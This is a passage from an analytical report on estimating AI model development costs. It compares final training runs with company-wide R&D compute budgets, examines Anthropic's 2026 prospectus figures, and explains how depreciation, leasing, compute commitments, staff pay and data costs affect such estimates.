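These multipliers cover the development of one model, while Denain and Wu's shares cover everything a company did in a year, including work on products it abandoned and ideas it might use much later. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million by the estimate above. Applying Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2 would give a development cost of about $860 million, while applying OpenAI's company-wide ratio would give $4 billion. The larger figure would include most of a year's research at OpenAI, some of which went into reasoning models and video generation.

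Growth adds to the difference because a company that is expanding quickly spends part of this year's budget on larger models that will come out next year or later. Denain and Wu's one-quarter delay only partly corrects for this. If the cost of final runs triples each year and the true delay is six months, the final runs that the budget paid for cost about a third more than the ones counted, so a measured share of 10% should be 13%.

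The shares are also measured in dollars, while Cottier and colleagues applied their multiplier to chip-hours, and some of their evidence was in FLOP. If final runs take 10% of the budget but achieve twice the utilisation of other research, they account for about 18% of the FLOP, and the multiplier falls from 10 in dollars to 5.5 in FLOP.

The prices are also mismatched, because the totals are what the companies paid, while the estimates of final runs assume $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. If a company paid more than that, or paid for reserved chips it didn't use, the estimates will understate its final runs' share of the bill.

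Some of the increase could still be real. The earlier multiplier is based on models released between 2020 and 2022, before developers put so much effort into synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Nobody has applied one method to both periods, so it's hard to know how much of the gap comes from a change in research rather than a difference in what each estimate includes.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

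OpenAI's research budget grew in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Previous generations had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

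Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers everything after pre-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training, though the saving varies between benchmarks. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are not estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

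OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but post-training needs many experiments, and each takes longer and costs more on a larger model. It also needs suitable tasks and data, which take time to design. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic's coding models, and Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though it's unclear how much this influenced the decision.

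Measuring the final training run in dollars instead of FLOP would not have revealed the growth in OpenAI's effort. GPT-5's final run was almost certainly cheaper as well as smaller, so anyone following only the flagship's final run would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back, when its R&D budget was growing. If OpenAI's compute prices fell in line with H100 rents, which dropped 23% between September 2024 and June 2025, the amount of compute it bought for research more than doubled.

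The evidence for the direction of this change is stronger than the evidence for its size. The $9 billion was a projection, and the 2024 figure depends on the guess about amortisation. With four-year amortisation, 2024 spending would have been $7 billion, and a rise to $9 billion would be only 29%. It is also unclear what counts as GPT-5's training compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

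GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though compute for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected this pattern to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the whole run. After that, developers could expand post-training only by making the whole run bigger.

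### Can followers skip the experiments?

A company behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for others, so it might avoid many experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But most of the difference between MiniMax's share and a leader's disappears when the Hailuo models are excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and including the hardware missing from Z.ai's accounts would bring it closer.

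Other developers have copied some AI systems quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before its full details were public. The copy, RoseTTAFold, used perhaps half the compute but scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much.

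Despite these cases, *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on other research as on final training runs, so learning from rivals has not removed the need for their own experiments. A follower also has to work out which details matter and then spend months on a new run, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models.

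These points are reasonable, but we can't tell from the spending shares how much followers save. A follower may use its savings to try more ideas of its own. Its total spending then falls less than expected, and the final run's share hardly changes. A better test would compare what two companies spent to reach the same level of performance, but no such comparison exists for whole research programmes.

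Training on another model's answers, which developers loosely call distillation, probably saves more. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on R1's outputs, and it scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. The fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training. The gains are smaller across a broad set of tasks, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9% on the same competition. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

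Copying and distillation make both measures harder to compare between companies. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run. A follower learns from the published results, spends $200 million on its own experiments, and does an identical final run. The two final runs use the same FLOP and cost the same, but the leader's whole programme costs more than three times as much. The follower might also use the leader's outputs to cut the FLOP of its final run by two-thirds, but its model would still depend on the computation that went into the leader's.

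OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only 15 times as much on final training runs. It spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute and 18 times as much on final runs. R&D compute budgets are a better guide to the resources each company used, but they don't show what the two Chinese companies would have had to spend if others hadn't developed similar models first.

When a developer distills another company's model, the price it pays for the outputs may not reflect their value. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained around 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, these would cost $1.5 million, or about 1% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Neither MiniMax's budget nor its FLOP count would include the resources Anthropic used for research and training.

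## What company accounts show and how accounting choices change it

Epoch AI had to piece together OpenAI's R&D compute budget from press reports, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has now published its own figures. They appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, and amendments on November 2 and 10 added third-quarter results and a total for its computing contracts. MiniMax and Z.ai had already disclosed their computing bills in Hong Kong, but Anthropic's is far larger. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic would be the first standalone developer of frontier AI to list its shares.

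Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders their first audited annual accounts for the company. Most of the figures below come from the 2026 results, which are still unaudited.

### Anthropic's computing bill

Compute and infrastructure is Anthropic's largest expense. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) breaks down this expense for the first half of each year.

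| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Running Claude for free users (upper estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (lower estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

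The first three rows come from Anthropic's accounts, and the last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware. The $5.93 billion is the $8.95 billion minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because the calculation uses the highest possible figure for free access and counts the whole cost of revenue as computing. If part of that cost paid for something else, such as customer support, the amount left for research computing would be higher.

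Outsiders have little basis for splitting Anthropic's chip costs between training and other uses, because the company runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. The same chip could be used to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night.

The remainder also mixes three activities. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, so internal use may be a large part of the remainder. The $5.93 billion is therefore a minimum for the three activities together but not for training alone. If final training runs made up the same 10% to 23% share as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion in those six months.

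Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, to $9.9 billion, but a change in prices makes the increase harder to interpret. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of computing came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Anthropic doesn't disclose the price difference. If short-term computing cost 50% more, the third quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion at multi-year prices, and the quantity grew by 47%. If it cost twice as much, the quantity grew by 32%. Both calculations assume that Anthropic bought little short-term computing in the second quarter.

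SpaceX may have supplied much of the $5.0 billion. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month ($3.75 billion a quarter) for computing. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to use even more short-term computing soon, so its spending could keep growing faster than its computing capacity.

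Anthropic's net loss is nearly useless as a measure of effort. It reached $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that arose because the company's rising valuation made investors' convertible notes more valuable. Comparing the cash Anthropic has raised with the cash it still holds is no better, because customers paid for most of the roughly $26 billion of computing it used between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that Anthropic has "spent very little money", since it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

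### How earlier estimates compare

Before the filing, estimates based on press reports put Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 at $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a blog post about leaked drafts of the prospectus, gives a total of $7.3 billion.

A blog post is weak evidence, but the $7.3 billion fits the published accounts. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. This implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.9 billion of the $7.3 billion for the last quarter. That is about what one would expect, since the expense was about $2.0 billion in the quarter before and $3.4 billion in the quarter after. If the $7.3 billion is right, the press-based total was only 7% too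 low.

The press estimate of $4.1 billion for training in 2025 is harder to check. Training, research and internal use together made up at least half of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at least two-thirds a year later. Applying those shares to $7.3 billion gives $3.8 billion to $4.8 billion for 2025. The estimate is within that range, but this doesn't confirm it, because the range also covers research and internal use and is based on minimum shares.

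Another leak is also consistent with the accounts. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* relays a report by the writer Ed Zitron that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon's cloud business in the first nine months of 2025, on revenue of about $2.55 billion. The accounts put revenue for those months at $2.545 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If Zitron's Amazon figure is right, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on computing from Google and other suppliers, which is plausible. Computing costs were 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Zitron's expectation that costs would outrun revenue as the company grew has so far proved wrong.

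Press figures for revenue were also close to the accounts. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, written before the filing, gives $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the accounts imply $4.7 billion. Leaked company totals were therefore accurate to within several percent, whereas engineering estimates of a single run can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The leaks probably came from the same bookkeeping as the accounts, and so use the same definitions.

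### Expensing or capitalising development

Expensing a cost means counting all of it in the year it arises, while capitalising it means recording it as an asset and spreading it over later years. American rules generally require companies to expense research and development. International standards, which companies listed in Hong Kong commonly use, also require companies to expense research, but require them to capitalise development once they can show that the project is feasible and likely to earn money.

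Suppose a developer spends $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion on model development in three successive years. If it expenses everything, its accounts show those three figures. If it capitalises everything and writes off half of each year's spending that year and half the next, they show $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $3 billion. The second set of accounts understates effort in the third year by a quarter. It also shows costs tripling and then doubling, although spending doubled both times.

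OpenAI's 2024 investor documents spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which raises the same problem. A profit-and-loss statement alone may not show how much computing a company used in a given year, so analysts should look for the original spending in the cash-flow statement or the notes on assets.

### The assumed life of a chip

The owner of a chip has to spread its cost over the years it expects to use it. The usual method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount each year:

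cost per hour = installed price / (years of life × 8,760)

For a chip that costs $40,000 installed and has no resale value at the end of its life, the assumed lifespan changes the hourly cost considerably. The last column multiplies each hourly cost by the 80 million chip-hours of the hypothetical training run.

| Assumed life | Cost per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1.14 | $91 million |
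| 5 years | $0.91 | $73 million |
| 6 years | $0.76 | $61 million |

These costs exclude electricity, buildings and staff. They also spread the chip's price over every hour of its life, including idle hours. If a chip with a five-year life is in use only 70% of the time, each hour of use costs $1.30 rather than $0.91.

Straight-line depreciation also differs from the method Cottier and colleagues used. If a chip loses 28% of its remaining value each year, the $40,000 chip costs about $1.28 an hour in its first year and 34 cents in its fifth. Under five-year straight-line depreciation, it costs 91 cents an hour in both years. Company accounts therefore tend to understate the cost of a run on new chips and overstate the cost of one on old chips.

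The largest cloud companies have changed the assumed life of their servers several times. Microsoft lengthened it from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did the same in 2023. Alphabet's change, which also covered network equipment, cut its 2023 depreciation by about $3.9 billion. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. The same month, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. It expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion.

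These accounting decisions didn't change the number of chips or the work they did. Extending a server's assumed useful life from four years to six cuts its annual depreciation by a third, so a company could buy 50% more servers and report the same depreciation. Amazon and Meta may both have had good reasons for their choices, since they use their servers differently, but the depreciation they report depends partly on how long each expects its servers to last.

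### Renting, leasing and owning

A developer that rents computing from a cloud company records the rent as an expense when the capacity becomes available, and doesn't choose how many years to spread the cost of hardware over. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing this way, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it is increasingly leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the cost over time.

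How a developer reports a five-year deal for one chip at $10,000 a year depends on the type of contract. If the deal is for a cloud service, the developer reports an expense of $10,000 each year. If it is a finance lease, accountants treat it much like buying the chip with a loan. At an interest rate of 8%, the developer records an asset worth about $40,000, then reports $8,000 of depreciation each year, plus interest that falls from about $3,200 in the first year to $700 in the last.

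Interest usually appears below operating profit in the accounts, so the developer's reported computing expense could fall by 20% even though it pays the same rent for the same chip. As Anthropic moves from cloud services to leases, its compute and infrastructure expense may grow more slowly than its use of computing. Anyone extending the series beyond 2026 will need to check where the company records its lease interest.

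Leasing also spreads a project across several companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* describes a financing vehicle in which Google supplies the chips, the investment firm Apollo lends money, Broadcom guarantees the debt, and Anthropic leases the equipment. Each company correctly reports its own part. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing linked to Anthropic's infrastructure plans, while CNN Chile puts the company's own debt at $6.2 billion.

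Adding up spending from different companies' accounts can easily count the same chips twice. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in the cloud company's capital spending and the rent appears in Anthropic's expenses. An estimate of total spending on AI should include only one of these.

### Dividing the bill between training and serving

When a company uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, how it divides their cost between the two depends partly on judgement. The company needs spare capacity for busy hours. When that capacity sits idle or runs low-priority experiments, the company could reasonably charge it to either activity.

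Moving a tenth of Anthropic's first-half computing bill, or about $0.9 billion, from research to customer service would reduce the minimum for training, research and internal use from $5.93 billion to $5.04 billion. The share of revenue left after serving costs would fall from 85% to 80%. The total bill and the operating loss would stay the same. Investors care a good deal about that share, so a company preparing to sell shares has some incentive to classify ambiguous costs as research. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but outsiders couldn't easily detect it.

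The accounts also omit the opportunity cost of using chips for research instead of serving customers. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 for each dollar of computing, counting all uses. The opportunity cost was therefore probably higher than the $5.93 billion of computing used for research.

### Internal prices and investors that sell computing

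Companies that own their chips also have to decide what to charge their own research teams for using them. If a team uses 100 million chip-hours, its computing costs $91 million at the 91 cents an hour that the hardware costs over five years, or $274 million at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour. The choice can triple the reported cost of a project, but it doesn't affect the accounts of the whole company, because one department's expense is another's income.

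Suppliers' profits also make the same TPU computing look more expensive in Anthropic's accounts than in Google's. Pricing both companies' computing at the same rate would better show how much research each can do.

Anthropic also buys computing from its own investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add another $15 billion. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. A supplier with a stake in its customer might charge less for computing to help the customer grow, or invest on generous terms and recover some of the money by charging more, so the contract price may not be what an unrelated buyer would pay.

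If an investor puts $10 billion into a developer, and the developer spends it all on that investor's chips at 25% above the market rate, the developer's accounts show $10 billion of computing that would have cost $8 billion elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each supplier, so outsiders can't check whether it pays more than the market rate. Some costs of deals with such investors may also be recorded separately from computing. CNN Chile reports $10.4 billion of other expenses in the first nine months of 2026, mainly from recording the assets and liabilities in financing agreements with partners.

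OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and a major shareholder. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to the audited statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That statement became public through Zitron's reporting rather than an official filing.

### Commitments are not spending

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for future capacity. Commitments can be an early sign of a developer's plans, but they are much larger than current spending, and totals for the same company differ greatly.

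IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) repeats a total that Reuters took from a confidential draft in September. Tom's Hardware, Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Grandhi (2026) in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* used the October filing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives Anthropic's own total from November 10.

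| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade |
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion for later capacity |
| Grandhi | $587 billion (his two figures added) | $266 billion of minimum commitments and $321 billion of leases not yet begun |
| Tom's Hardware | $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the filing, including maximums and estimates |
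| Anthropic, by way of Observer | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, some lasting until 2045 |

Some of the increase reflects new contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion in June 2026. Quarterly computing expense roughly doubled over the same period. The rise in commitments also casts doubt on UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which dates the $417 billion of agreements in Forlini's total to the end of 2025. Anthropic probably signed most of them later.

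The rest of the variation comes from what each total includes. Tom's Hardware counts the SpaceX agreements at their maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. But Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice at the end of March 2027, it might have to pay about $22 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, which begins in December 2026.

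The same total includes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay for TPUs delivered from 2028 to 2031, and about $20 billion for AMD chips under a deal with no fixed dollar commitment. Without these two deals and SpaceX, the lower total falls from $782 billion to about $517 billion. Some of that could also lapse. For example, either side can end $34.9 billion of the contract with the cloud company Lambda if Lambda doesn't secure its buildings in time.

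The November 2 amendment also contains two very different totals. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports $320 billion in the table of contractual obligations and an overall total, at that time, of $895.4 billion. The difference presumably consists mostly of leases that had not begun and contracts signed after September 30. Neither total includes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments without fixed dollar commitments, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* also mentions. The TPU and AMD deals probably make up most of those possible payments. If so, the named deals account for only about $640 billion of the $895.4 billion, and roughly $250 billion comes from new or enlarged contracts and from deals that the October filing didn't describe.

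Only a small part of these sums is due soon. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly twice its third-quarter expense rate of about $40 billion a year. The total commitment is about 23 times that annual rate. The total also doesn't separate research from serving customers, and Anthropic can decide how to use the chips when they arrive.

### What the accounts leave out

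Audited accounts record the costs a company incurred. The total reflects failed runs, idle chips and private discounts, which outsiders usually have to guess. The company also has to apply its accounting rules consistently or disclose changes, so growth rates calculated from its accounts are more meaningful than those calculated from unrelated leaks. But auditors don't assess whether a chip-hour contributed to a better model or publish a cost for each model.

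One of two gaps that Strauss and O'Reilly identify in Anthropic's disclosures concerns its dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in the company, sell it computing and distribute its models. Anthropic doesn't report how much it pays to each or earns through each. It also hasn't filed its contracts to buy computing from them, although American securities rules require companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends.

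The second gap is in physical quantities. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived and is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with oil and gas, where producers must report how much they extract, their average sale price and their average production cost. They argue that existing rules could largely close the first gap, but that the second needs new standards for AI companies, including a common definition of a token.

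Neither Anthropic nor the regulator seems to have replied publicly. Companies usually say little while preparing to sell shares, so the silence isn't very informative. Some of these disclosures are reasonable to oppose, since detailed costs and supplier terms would help competitors. A token is also a poor common unit, because a large model may do far more arithmetic per token than a small one. Figures for delivered and used capacity would be more useful for measuring development effort, particularly if the company separated research from serving customers.

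Without those figures, even an exact dollar total gives only a rough FLOP count. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose each supplier's share or power capacity. If all of the $5.93 billion had paid for H100s at $2 an hour each and 35% utilisation, it would have bought about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. With prices of $1.50 to $3 and utilisation of 15% to 35%, the ranges Denain and Wu used for Chinese developers, the total could be between 1.1 × 10^27 and 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

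## Staff and data costs

Even an exact FLOP count for Anthropic would leave out the work of the people who decide which experiments to run and the people who wrote the text its models learn from. A dollar total can include staff pay and data costs, but many published totals omit them.

### Estimating staff costs from author lists

Developers rarely disclose what they paid the people who worked on a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated this for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by multiplying four numbers:

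staff cost = contributors × share of working time × annual pay × years of development

The study counted contributors from the credits in each model's paper, which list 25 people for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. It took pay figures from two salary websites, one for Google's software engineers and the other for researchers, engineers and managers across the AI industry. It put base salaries at $140,000 to $160,000 a year and equity (shares or rights to shares in the company) at $35,000 to $490,000 a year. Taxes and benefits added 25% to 40% to the salary.

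| Share of development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| R&D staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

(One passage of the paper gives 21% instead of 19%.)

The share of working time that contributors spent on each model is close to a guess. For every model except Gemini Ultra, the study assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. At the median, GPT-4's 284 contributors equal 57 full-time people and would cost about $19 million for each year of development. The yearly cost would be $5 million at 5% and $75 million at 80%. If staff make up 40% of a model's cost at the median, they make up 14% at the low end and 73% at the high end. A long author list partly averages out differences between individuals, but it doesn't correct an error in the assumed average.

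Author lists are also an imperfect record of who did the work. They may include an adviser who spent a few days on the project and omit someone who spent months on an idea that failed.

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues consider it unusually high. Google credited more than three times as many people on the model as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The study assumed that the 428 people listed only as "Contributors" typically spent about 1% of their time on it, which may be too high. Google also gets its chips cheaply, which lowers the other costs and so raises the staff share. At cloud-rental prices, which were about six times the amortised cost for Gemini Ultra's final run, the share would fall to about 13%.

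The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although hardware costs for the whole development process rose from $4 million to $90 million. The study applied the same pay and working-time assumptions to both models, which weakens the evidence that the ratio is stable. It also says its pay figures may be unreliable for OpenAI's early years.

### Staff costs in company accounts

Epoch AI has broken down the total spending of three companies. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, which don't separate staff from other costs.

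| Share of total spending | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Other compute, mainly serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | Up to 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Compute therefore takes 57% to 70% of spending, and staff seem to matter less than in the four-model study. Much of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues divide by the cost of developing one model, while Epoch AI divides by each company's total spending, including marketing and the cost of serving customers. If we count only staff and R&D compute, the staff share rises to 25% at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai.

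Those figures still aren't fully comparable, because a company's payroll includes salespeople and administrators, and because the two sources price computing differently. MiniMax and Z.ai mostly rent their computing, which on average costs about twice the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues used. A model with a staff share of 40% at amortised cost would have a share of 25% at rental prices, so the gap between the two sources is much smaller than it appears from the headline percentages.

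Anthropic's prospectus lists personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The Tribune's figures for revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $34.5 billion, of which personnel made up 14% and compute and infrastructure about 55%.

Anthropic's staff cost about $3.1 billion in the first half of the year, compared with at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal computing, so staff made up about a third of the combined cost. The share for research staff alone would be lower, but the $3.1 billion leaves out a large part of what Anthropic has promised its employees.

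### Pay that rises with the share price

Anthropic pays many employees partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to hand over shares after a period of work and, in Anthropic's case, only if the company goes public. Because of that second condition, Anthropic had recorded no expense for them by the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If it had listed then, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once. Adding this to first-half staff costs would raise the staff share from a third to about half, though some of the $2.9 billion relates to work done in 2025.

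Anthropic has a further $23.7 billion of RSU expense to recognize over an average of about 2.1 years, or about $11 billion a year if spread evenly. Third-quarter personnel costs were $6.8 billion at an annual rate, so reported personnel costs could more than double after the listing even without new hires.

Paying in equity also makes the same researcher more expensive when investors become more optimistic. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If the company offers each new hire a fixed number of shares, the dollar cost of an offer rises with the share price. It can offer fewer shares, but competing offers from rivals limit how much it can reduce the number.

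The prospectus gives individual pay only for senior executives, but their awards show how much the recorded cost of shares can depend on the award date. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025, then worth $9.26 million. They were worth $30.3 million by the end of the year, and would be worth $127 million at the $74 listing price that Mint mentions. The accounts keep the value from the award date, so the same number of shares awarded to a colleague in December would appear to cost more than three times as much.

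Salaries changed far less. Amodei's rose from $600,000 to $700,000, and chief financial officer Krishna Rao's from $700,000 to $850,000. Rao's total reported pay for 2025 was only $720,250 because it excluded the 14 million share options he was granted in 2024. At the year-end share price, those options had a paper gain of about $229 million. One year's reported pay can therefore exclude nearly all of what a person stands to receive.

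Total gains on employee stock options would be a poor measure of effort. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts the paper gain on all of Anthropic's outstanding options at $98.2 billion in June 2026, about 20 times its personnel costs for nine months. Most of that gain comes from investors valuing the company more highly after it granted the options, which had an average exercise price of $2.89.

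### A larger workforce or a more expensive one

Headcount helps to show how much of the growth in staff costs comes from hiring and how much from higher costs per employee. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel costs | $489 million | $1,711 million | × 3.5 |
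| Employees at the end of the quarter | About 1,960 | About 5,300 | × 2.7 |
| Cost per employee for the quarter | About $249,000 | About $323,000 | × 1.3 |

Most of the increase came from hiring. The cost per employee rose by about 30%, excluding restricted stock units (RSUs), so the full increase was probably larger. Stock-based pay grew much faster in the first half of the year, from $286 million to $2.2 billion. If headcount also grew 2.7 times over that period, stock expense per employee nearly tripled.

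Buybacks of employees' shares complicate these comparisons. Anthropic let longer-serving staff sell up to a fifth of their shares in 2025, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Amodei's reported pay for that year includes $1.15 million from a buyback. A much larger sale of $4.66 billion in April 2026 may help explain why personnel costs were higher in the second quarter than in the third.

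Headcount has the advantage that a rising valuation doesn't inflate it. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. But the numbers are rough for companies that haven't filed accounts. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms' estimates of OpenAI's headcount have been about twice the press's figures.

A company's total headcount also provides little information about what its staff are working on. OpenAI tracks documented workweeks by research area, and those spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. Some of that increase came from researchers who moved from other projects, which would not change the headcount. A headcount also doesn't adjust for ability, which is one reason economists prefer to use spending divided by a wage.

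### What training data costs

Developers collect public web text for almost nothing, buy licences from publishers, and pay people to write or grade examples. For reinforcement learning they also need training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks where software can score the model's attempts.

A FLOP count leaves out payments for staff and data. DeepSeek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3 used about $10,000 of chip time. If experts paid $50 an hour wrote 10,000 examples for such a stage, spending an hour on each, the examples would cost $500,000, 50 times as much as the chip time.

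Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, argue that data would be the largest cost of all if developers paid its authors. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated each dataset's replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch:

data cost = words / (30 words a minute × 60) × $3.85 an hour

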